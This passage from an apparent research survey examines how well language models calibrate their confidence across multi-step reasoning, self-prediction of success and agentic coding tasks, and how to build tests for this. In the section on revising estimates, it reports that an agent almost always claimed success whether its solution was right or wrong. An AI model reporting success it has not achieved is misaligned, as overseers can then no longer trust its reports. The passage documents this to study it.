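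Each step is about 97% likely to be right, but the final answer is only about 54% likely to be right. A model that based its confidence on a typical step would state 97% and be overconfident by 43 points.

Small misjudgments about each step can produce a large misjudgment about the answer. If an answer depends on 20 independent steps, all of which must be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the answer will be right 82% of the time. If each step is right 97% of the time, that falls to 54%. A model that believed its steps were 99% reliable when they were 97% reliable would therefore be about 27 points too confident in the answer, whereas the same mistake about a single recalled fact would make it only two points too confident.

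### When the steps are not independent

The 54% figure assumes that mistakes in different steps are unrelated. Without that assumption, the chance that all twenty steps are right can be anywhere from 40% to 97%, even if each step is right 97% of the time. It is 97% if all the mistakes fall in the same 3% of problems, perhaps because the model misread them. It is 40% if no problem contains more than one mistake, because the mistakes then spread over 20 × 3%, or 60%, of the problems.

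A model that checks its work can repair a mistake and still reach the right answer after a wrong step. If checking repaired 80% of mistakes and the remaining ones were still independent, each step would fail 0.6% of the time, and the answer would be right 89% of the time. But a model that misunderstood a rule when applying it may well misunderstand it again when checking. If it does, the check makes the working look more reliable without making the answer more likely to be right.

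Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe an extreme version of this, which they call lock-in. The model starts with a guess, then builds on text that already supports it. Its reasoning becomes more consistent and its confidence rises, but its chance of being right doesn't change. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models sometimes abandon a first guess. Their experiment adds little support for lock-in, because they report overconfidence above 25 points at every length of reasoning alongside an ECE as low as 0.015. These figures cannot both be right, since ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

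There is better evidence that models often settle on an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracks the probability of a model's final answer after each sentence of its working. In most cases, a single sentence raised that probability from about what it was before any working to about its final value. Gemma 4 26B often reached this jump after 13% to 23% of the working, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that across five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. The later text may still be a useful check, but its length does not measure how thoroughly the model tested the answer.

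### Why token probability fails after written working

As Michael and colleagues warned, once a model's written reasoning has stated an answer, the model assigns the final answer token a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, called this implicit answer conditioning and tested it on models that answer questions about images.

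Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how well discarding the least confident answers first removes the wrong ones. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so the ratio measures discrimination, as AUROC does. The table gives their results for versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures.

| Version | Accuracy | Ratio, token probability | Ratio, output consistency |
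|---|---|---|---|
| No written working | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Prompted to show working | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

The reasoning model was the most accurate, but its token probabilities were almost useless for finding its errors. Output consistency, measured over ten sampled answers, became a much better indicator of errors, though not on every task. On identifying cat and dog breeds, where reasoning did not improve accuracy, the ratio for consistency fell from 0.525 to 0.223 in the reasoning model.

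To find what inflated the model's confidence, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions whose working mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had scored with no working at all. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer workings tended to go with lower confidence, so length could not explain the inflation.

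Measuring token probabilities throughout the working, instead of only at the answer, does not clearly solve the problem. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that these probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether the final answer was right or wrong, and that calibration worsened in later steps. Some systems discard attempts whose token probabilities dip too low along the way. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), this filtering detects, in large part, the length of the working, as shorter attempts are more often right. A tester who wants to use such a score should first check that it predicts correct answers better than the token count does.

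### A benchmark of 685,000 long answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these measures. It has two experiments, and the 685,000 answers are from the second.

In the first experiment, Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 open models on multiple-choice questions and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was substantially higher on multi-step sets, such as school word problems (GSM8K) and graduate-level science (GPQA), than on MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall. They conclude that token probabilities become unreliable when a question needs several dependent steps. However, lower accuracy probably explains part of the difference, because all but the reasoning models had to answer each word problem with a single letter, without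 writing out any working.

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made ECE worse in most model families. Many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Mistral's models were the main exception. Results for reasoning models differed by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also put nearly all the probability on one letter, while Qwen3 and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output weighed several options in their working and kept more varied probabilities. These models were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Token probabilities can therefore still be useful after written working, but a tester has to check their spread before using them. ECE alone can miss a lack of spread, as it did with the flat model that always wrote 0.55.

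Token probabilities that look nearly identical can evidently still help tell right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, rescaled the token probabilities of four chat models that answered without written working. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, better than the models' stated confidence did. Müller and colleagues' claim that recalibration cannot fix collapsed probabilities is therefore too strong as a general rule, because it assumes that the information about individual answers is gone.

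In the second experiment, 12 tuned and reasoning models wrote long answers to questions from eight sets, with 250 questions from each. Müller and colleagues compared four measures on the same answers:

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a probability after answering | Mostly a few high values; slightly better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss |
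| P(True) | The probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | Close to 1 for many models, right or wrong |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Multiplies confidence over all the tokens of the answer | Close to 0, because the answers are long |
| Output consistency | The share of repeated answers that agree | Well calibrated across models and question sets |

Output consistency was the only measure that remained reliable. This makes sense for multi-step work, because a slip in one run is unlikely to produce the same wrong number in nine others, although a misconception shared across runs still can.

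On the multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately, so the calibration is for judgments such as "option B is wrong", not for whole answers. A model that rejected every option would be perfectly consistent and right on three quarters of its judgments. The arithmetic questions do not have this problem because they had open numerical answers.

### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

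Three studies from 2025 seem to disagree about this. The most favourable, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and, after each answer, chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The table shows one pair, Qwen2.5 and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

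| Question set | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 | Accuracy, reasoning version | ECE, Qwen2.5 | ECE, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.9% | 78.5% | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| MMLU-Pro, other | 56.0% | 64.6% | 0.230 | 0.039 |
| SuperGPQA, mathematics | 48.5% | 59.2% | 0.230 | 0.115 |
| SuperGPQA, other | 33.3% | 40.1% | 0.431 | 0.245 |

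Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models did better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full tables show this in only 32, because the expected calibration error (ECE) in the third row got worse. The main results for Qwen3 are probably a copying error, because they match those for another model, QwQ, to the last digit and don't match Qwen3's accuracy in the follow-up tests. Neither problem changes the overall pattern.

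The two factual sets are the most informative because accuracy on them hardly differed between the two kinds of model. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 was slightly less accurate on NonambigQA but had a much lower ECE, so greater accuracy cannot explain its better calibration.

Yoon and colleagues then edited the model's working to see which parts affected calibration. When they removed the alternatives and changes of direction, keeping only the text that led straight to the answer, ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. With no working, it was 0.150. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence had little effect.

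Written working can improve a model's confidence estimate even when it doesn't change the answer, including on simple factual questions. When the model was asked who set up Athens' council of 500, its answer was Cleisthenes at every point in the working. Its confidence fell when Pericles came up as an alternative and rose again when he was ruled out.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are much more critical in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked four reasoning models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on five question sets. On the hard sets, stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. They also varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini could reason. On questions that a model got wrong at every setting, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the lowest setting to the highest.

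Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that more reasoning can worsen calibration on climate and public-health statements. They took 300 sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, hid the confidence label scientists had given each one, and asked models to choose the original label from low, medium, high or very high. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly for 41.7% of the sentences. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model's average label was 6% above the scientists' without reasoning and 21% above it at 384 tokens. On labels for how likely substances are to cause cancer, this overestimate grew from 16% to 36%.

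#### How far the results can be reconciled

Lacombe and colleagues tested whether a model could estimate experts' confidence in climate statements, while the other two studies looked at a model's confidence in its own answers. A model could be certain that the right label for a statement is "low". The model's labels were too high, which shows that it overrates the evidence for scientific claims. This matters to users but does not contradict Yoon and colleagues. Some of the changes in accuracy could also be due to chance, which can shift a score on 300 statements by more than 5 points.

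Lacombe and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a search engine, and its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the climate reports are online, with the labels printed after the sentences, so Gemini may have just looked up the answers.

In the other two studies, Yoon and colleagues show that reasoning models are better calibrated than similar models that do not reason, while Mei and colleagues show that these models are still overconfident. The studies make different comparisons, so both findings can be true of one model. In the table above, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE on the last set that was 0.186 lower than the non-reasoning version's, but still 0.245.

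Difficulty explains much of the variation in ECE between sets. Mei and colleagues found that ECE rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.69 for Claude and almost exactly −1 for Gemini. ECE rises this way when confidence stays high on every set, as with the flat model that always stated 85%.

The rise in ECE on wrongly answered questions is weaker evidence than it looks. These questions were selected because the model got them wrong, so accuracy is zero, ECE equals mean confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated model would score badly. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. With more reasoning, it gives 80% to each and gets those 60 and another 20 right. It is calibrated both times, but ECE on the 20 questions it gets wrong both times rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

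Mei and colleagues tested two models and found that deeper reasoning improved average calibration over all the questions. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. Selection cannot explain this result, because the comparison includes every question.

A plausible explanation for this difference is that more reasoning can solve a physics problem but cannot supply a date the model never learned. Some reasoning may still help with factual questions by bringing up rival answers, as it did for Cleisthenes, but further reasoning may then make the model's preferred answer look better supported without adding evidence. Yoon and colleagues found that making a model continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration further. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That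 Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent link between the length of reasoning and confidence, so extra text alone is not enough to raise confidence.

The way of asking for confidence also affects the results. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number, as Mei and colleagues had, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE on NonambigQA mostly disappeared. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.380, compared with 0.374 for the original. Its AUROC was still much higher, at 0.770 compared with 0.672. The improvement in ranking answers therefore seems to depend less on how confidence is requested than the improvement in the level of confidence does.

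There is fairly good evidence that reasoning is better than no reasoning. The evidence also suggests that deeper reasoning helps when it produces more right answers. The evidence that deeper reasoning hurts when the model lacks the necessary fact comes mainly from two models from early 2025 and one question set.

### What the 2026 studies add

Kumaran asked models to answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". Across four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for confidence stated in words and 0.20 for confidence stated as a number, compared with about 0.02 for token probability.

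A model might use its confidence to make the choice, which would produce such a difference even if confidence were a real estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but predicted correctness little better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects readiness to stand by an answer.

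Stated confidence was also the better predictor of the choice in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on questions up to expert level. This may explain what Mei and colleagues saw on SimpleQA. If longer reasoning makes a model more likely to stand by its answer, its stated confidence could rise even when its accuracy does not. Nobody has tested this by varying the depth of reasoning in Kumaran's set-up.

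Expressions of doubt in a model's working do not reliably indicate that its answer is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 workings from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgments were often unrelated or negatively related to correctness. Similarly, in the editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues, removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident on TriviaQA but raised its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges had lowered confidence overall without helping to identify the wrong answers.

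None of these studies covers the strongest closed models of late 2026. Those models solve many of the older problems almost every time, so researchers will need harder questions to test them.

### Building a reasoning test

Testers can test well for accumulating errors by varying the number of steps while keeping the kind of step the same, for example by adding constraints to a logic puzzle or operations to a calculation. If each step were independently right 97% of the time, accuracy would be 86% after five steps, 74% after ten, 54% after twenty and 30% after forty. A model whose stated confidence stayed at 90% would go from 4 points overconfident to 60. Testers should compare confidence with measured accuracy, which can differ greatly from these figures because of self-checking and mistakes shared between steps. The problems should also be new, because a model that recalls a familiar answer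 may not need the steps.

The model needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning. Müller and colleagues first allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens, but had to raise the limit to 10,240 because some models ran out. Qwen3's reasoning version used an average of 6,827 tokens for its long answers to GPQA, but Kale measured ECE for mathematics and logic on outputs of at most 450 tokens.

To measure the effect of reasoning depth, the tester should give one model the same questions at several reasoning settings and ask for its confidence in the same words each time. The tester should compute accuracy, ECE and AUROC over all questions, including those the model gets right. Half the questions should be solvable by reasoning and half should ask for obscure facts, with similar accuracy on both halves at the lowest setting. If ECE rises with depth only on the factual questions, that supports the explanation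 based on missing knowledge.

For each question, the tester should record the confidence the model states after answering and collect about ten independent attempts. Ten attempts cost roughly ten times as much as one, but agreement among them is the best-supported measure of confidence so far for answers with long workings. If that is too expensive, repeating only a random subset of the questions is enough to show whether stated confidence follows agreement closely enough to replace it.

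## Testing whether a model can predict its own success

Asking a model the same question ten times shows roughly how often it answers correctly. In a self-assessment test, the model estimates that rate before it starts or partway through. If the estimate is good, a user can drop a task the model will probably fail, or give it to a person or another model, before paying for a full attempt.

### One attempt or many

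Asking a model whether a particular answer is right is different from asking how often it would get the question right. If a model solves a puzzle in six attempts out of ten, the best answer to the second question is 60%, whether or not the next attempt succeeds. In their work on capability, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question, enough to estimate the model's success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points or less. They also showed three open models only the questions and asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly.

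When such a forecast is scored against a single attempt, luck raises the Brier score by an average of *μ*(1 − *μ*) for a question with success rate *μ*. The published results let us calculate this amount for each question set, because confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1 has an expected score of 1/3 minus the average of *μ*(1 − *μ*) when scored against the success rate. The table gives Brier scores for confidence stated before answering, and the last column shows how much luck would add.

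| Question set | Qwen3-8B, against success rate | gpt-oss-20b, against success rate | gpt-oss-20b, added by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.120 | 0.069 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 0.467 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.409 | 0.058 | 0.096 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.272 | 0.107 | 0.095 |

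A comparison between domains can change depending on whether a model's predictions are scored against its success rate or against single attempts. When the target is the success rate, gpt-oss-20b's score on obscure facts is more than three times its score on competition mathematics (AIME). The scores would be closer for single attempts, at about 0.22 and 0.15, because the model's AIME results vary more from one attempt to the next.

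Qwen3-8B did worse than random confidence on SimpleQA Verified, AIME and GPQA, while gpt-oss-20b did better than random on every dataset. gpt-oss-20b may have done better because it reasons before it replies, so it could have solved some of the mathematics problems before giving its estimate.

The success rate is the right quantity to predict when deciding whether to start a task or how many attempts to allow. A model with success rate *μ* has a 1 − (1 − *μ*)<sup>*k*</sup> chance of succeeding at least once in *k* independent attempts, so a model with a 60% success rate has a 97% chance of solving a puzzle within four attempts. The result of a single attempt predicts this chance poorly. On 500 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues predicted whether Qwen3-8B would succeed at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on the known result of one attempt had a mean squared error of 0.154,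 while a small classifier that used the model's internal activity before the model answered had an error of 0.013.

### Predicting success on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on self-assessment in programming. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt included an instruction not to solve the problem and a warning that failing a task they had predicted they could solve would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks separately from making the estimates.

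Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Newer and larger models generally did no better on either measure. Among the Claude models, however, overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise as general ability increased. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

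Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for the reasoning models in this experiment, because they could otherwise solve the whole task before giving their estimates. The results may therefore not apply to reasoning models in normal use. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025.

### Decisions where failure is costly

In the second experiment, each model received a series of nine contracts to solve Python tasks. Solving a task earned a dollar, failing cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of each contract it accepted. On average, the model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

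The models mostly acted on their estimates. For each model, a threshold on its stated chance of success predicted nearly all of its decisions. The models were also risk averse, generally accepting an even bet only when their estimated odds of success were better than even. Their decisions were poor mainly because the estimates were too high. These results fit Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts a model's choices better than it predicts correctness.

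The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits most with experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. However, every model still predicted a success rate above 50% after eight contracts, although its prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

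AUROC improved only slightly, so most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable tasks accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable tasks accepted})$$

A model that accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones earns 6.5 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold so that it accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract, even though it is no better at telling them apart. A small drop in its estimated chances of success can have the same effect if many of those estimates were just above the threshold.

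The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore choose well just by knowing which programming tasks are hard for language models in general.

### Revising the estimate during the work

In the third experiment, ten models tried to fix reported problems in real software, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work.

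For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The final estimates had a significantly higher AUROC than the initial ones for only four of the ten models. The four reasoning models were no better than the others, although they could reason normally in this experiment.

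The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the work and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence grew faster on tasks they would eventually solve than on tasks they would fail, which at first made the two easier to tell apart. But confidence on the tasks they would fail kept growing, so the gap narrowed.

The feedback that agents get may explain this. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business software that almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, suboptimal or wrong. Mistakes in its code produced error messages, but breaking a company policy or making a poor choice usually produced no warning. Such an agent can fix every visible error and become more confident while its solution is still wrong.

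Overconfidence on agentic tasks also appears in somewhat newer models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27%. Their estimates of success were too high both before and after they attempted the tasks, even when the final estimate came from an adversarial review.

Models can also overrate finished work that has no automatic test. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported average scores of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models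 also preferred their own output to better human work.

A model with this preference is a poor final check on its own work. But the preference doesn't measure overconfidence, because a model can choose between two pieces of work without estimating how likely either is to be good enough. It also doesn't show whether the models overlooked their own mistakes or just liked a familiar style. Including other models' work in the comparison, without saying who made what, would help separate these explanations.

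### Does a model know more about itself than about other models?

A model can predict its own results better than chance without any specific self-knowledge, for example by recognising that a question looks hard. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested for more specific self-knowledge by asking 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six sets, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific coding.

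Their main measure, pairwise calibration, compares two models at a time:

1. Model A and model B each say whether they can answer a question.
2. If A says yes and B says no, A is the more confident of the two.
3. Both models attempt the question, and the tester notes whether one did better.
4. Over all the questions, the tester measures whether the more confident model tends to be the one that does better.

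The result, Kendall's τ, is near 1 if the more confident model reliably does better and 0 if there is no relationship. Despite its name, pairwise calibration measures discrimination.

The average τ was only 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions from which Moran and Whiting had removed the supporting passages. It was 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on MathBench, their name for an easier mathematics set. Differences in overall accuracy between models can produce a positive τ even if no model can tell which questions it will answer correctly. For example, comparing a model that always predicts failure and always fails with one that often predicts success and succeeds would produce a positive τ. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every set except MathBench.

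On the factual sets, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. A single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence on SQuAD. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said no. If model A says yes to the eight easiest-looking questions out of ten and model B says yes to only the five easiest-looking, they disagree about three questions because A says yes more readily. This disagreement is not evidence that A is better at those three.

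The models' shared estimates of difficulty were also fairly inaccurate. On SQuAD, their correlation with the questions' actual difficulty was 0.59. This fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed questions on which the models' confidence or results were nearly unanimous. The estimates therefore identified very easy and nearly impossible questions, but were much less accurate for those in between.

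#### Why mathematics looked different

On MathBench, the more confident model tended to do better even when the two models had similar accuracy. This apparent self-knowledge came from pairs in which only one was a reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. The effect was not significant in pairs with two reasoning models or none. Moran and Whiting read the replies and found that the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

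Confidence obtained this way can be useful, but it is closer to confidence after answering, and getting it can take as much computation as producing the answer. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than chance in Kale's mathematics test when it was told not to solve the problems first.

Moran and Whiting also compared how well a model's own confidence and the average confidence of all 20 models predicted that model's results. They took one or two typical models for each set, asked each about every question 20 times, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence. The group's average predicted the model's results better in six of seven cases and almost equally well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 with the group's average and 0.622 with its own replies.

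Averaging many models removes noise, so the group might do better even if each model had some self-knowledge. The pairwise results also rest on one yes-or-no reply per model and question, which would miss a small difference in confidence, such as 70% versus 60%. The study is good evidence that models' plain yes-or-no forecasts contain little knowledge specific to themselves, but weaker evidence that the models have no such knowledge.

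#### Predicting success from past results

To test self-knowledge, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used records of past results to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 69.4% of the time and Qwen's 69.0%, so Llama had almost no advantage in predicting itself. But Llama answers about 66% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. Because neither model did much better than that, the comparison reveals little about self-knowledge.

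When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on these questions, and its knowledge of the subject evidently mattered more than any advantage Llama had from judging its own answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on past answers from eight models, with each answer marked right or wrong. When predicting whether Llama 3 70B's answers were right, it had an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence did. For Qwen3-32B's answers, its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence, even though the training records included none of that model's answers. Telling the predictor which model had written an answer made no meaningful difference.

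A predictor can therefore do well without access to a model's introspection. But Xiao and colleagues compared a trained predictor with models that had no comparable training, so the large gains don't prove that the models lack self-knowledge. The predictor also uses the finished answer, whose wording provides much of the evidence, so these results concern confidence after answering.

For agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) forecasts success from the outside before the work begins. It uses a standard model from educational testing, which in its simplest form is

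$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

where *θ* is the agent's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. The method estimates ability from the language model and the software that runs it, and difficulty from the task's materials. It gave useful predictions for new tasks and for new combinations of model and software.

### Evidence that models have some self-knowledge

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the main contrary evidence. It tested whether models could predict properties of their own hypothetical answers, such as whether their next number in a sequence would be even or what the second character of a reply would be. The models had to respond without written reasoning. Before fine-tuning, they did no better than always guessing the most common result. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on records of its own behaviour raised its average accuracy on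 new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same records to test whether it could predict the first model's behaviour equally well. GPT-4o, although generally the more capable model, predicted Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour with an accuracy 17 points lower than Llama's own. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions tended to follow the new behaviour, even though this training included no examples of self-prediction.

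*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the advantage could come from differences between the models instead of introspection. Llama's training or design may make it better suited to learning patterns in Llama's output. The experiment with changed behaviour partly answers this objection, because the predictions followed changes in behaviour that were not in the self-prediction records.

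Even if Binder and colleagues are right, a model that can predict its answer may not be able to predict whether that answer will be correct. For example, it may predict that it will choose option B but not that B will be wrong. Binder and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the lack of specific self-knowledge in Moran and Whiting's tests. The models in the Binder study also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as stories, and most work that people give to agents is longer still.

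#### Ratings of effort and ability

Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask a model about when predicting whether it will succeed. In *Beyond Confidence*, 12 models attempted questions from 38 tasks and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. Effort was most often the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability were more often the best predictors on factual recall.

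On average, each model's best rating had an AUROC 0.07 to 0.10 higher than its confidence rating. This overstates the benefit, because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the seven options, so the best could never score lower. But effort also tended to add the most information when combined with confidence, and this advantage doesn't depend on choosing a different rating for each model.

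Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings did not depend only on the questions. However, the models gave these ratings after answering, when they could see their own working. Only an additional experiment tested self-assessment before answering, by letting models decline hard questions after reflecting on their confidence, effort or ability.

| Accuracy on hard questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
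|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 28.2% | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| May decline, no reflection | 32.2% | 52.5% | 27.4% |
| May decline, reflects on confidence | 35.2% | 52.8% | 27.8% |
| May decline, reflects on effort | 39.4% | 53.0% | 27.0% |

Except in the first row, accuracy covers only the questions the model chose to answer. Reflecting on effort clearly helped Claude, barely affected Gemini, and left Llama slightly less accurate than with no reflection. Gemini's ratings before answering helped predict whether it would succeed, but it seldom used them to decline questions it would have got wrong. A tester should therefore score a model's forecasts separately from its decisions about which questions to answer.

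### Building a self-prediction test

The tester should ask for the forecast and the answer in separate conversations, so that the forecast can't influence the attempt. Repeating each attempt reduces the effect of luck, but 100 repeats may be too expensive for long tasks. With *k* independent attempts and an observed success rate *μ̂*, a correction gives an unbiased score against the true success rate *μ*:

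$$(p - \hat{\mu})^2 - \frac{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})}{k-1}$$

Here *p* is the model's forecast. The correction works with as few as two attempts per task, although the average is then noisy unless there are many tasks.

The tester should have reasoning models forecast their success both with and without reasoning, and check a sample of the outputs for attempts to solve the problem. If the forecast is good only when the model solves the problem first, the results should include how much compute the forecast used, because a forecast that takes as much compute as an attempt is of little use for deciding whether to make one.

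Testing a model for self-knowledge requires comparing its forecasts of its own success with an outsider's. The tester can ask several other models of similar accuracy to predict the first model's success, giving them the same questions and the same examples of its past results. If the model predicts its own success no better than they do, its forecasts may still be useful, but they are not evidence of self-knowledge. The test should include plenty of questions that some of these models can answer and others cannot, because a general sense of difficulty is enough to predict success on the rest.

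For long tasks, the tester should collect forecasts at fixed points and score the same tasks at every point. Agents finish some tasks early, so scoring only the unfinished ones would leave mostly long, difficult tasks at the later points. The model could then seem to grow more overconfident even if none of its forecasts changed. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by reusing an agent's last forecast at the later points after it submitted its work.

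## Checking whether an answer came from reasoning or from a familiar pattern

Results from a calibration test apply to new problems only if the model solves them the same way it solved the test problems. A model can reach an answer in at least three ways. It can recall a stored answer, apply a familiar solution template, or derive the answer from the details of the case.

A model can solve the Monty Hall problem, a well-known game-show puzzle, in any of three ways. In the puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and a sheep is behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a sheep and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three. The model may have stored the answer "switch". It may have learned a template in which the other unopened door is always the better bet,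 which would also solve a version with a hundred doors. Or it may work out how likely the host's choice of door was for each possible location of the car.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) gives a version that only the third route solves. One of the two sheep is worth a lot of money, and the contestant wants it instead of the car. The host cannot tell the sheep apart and randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep. The open door reveals the ordinary sheep.

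| Behind the contestant's door | Chance | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

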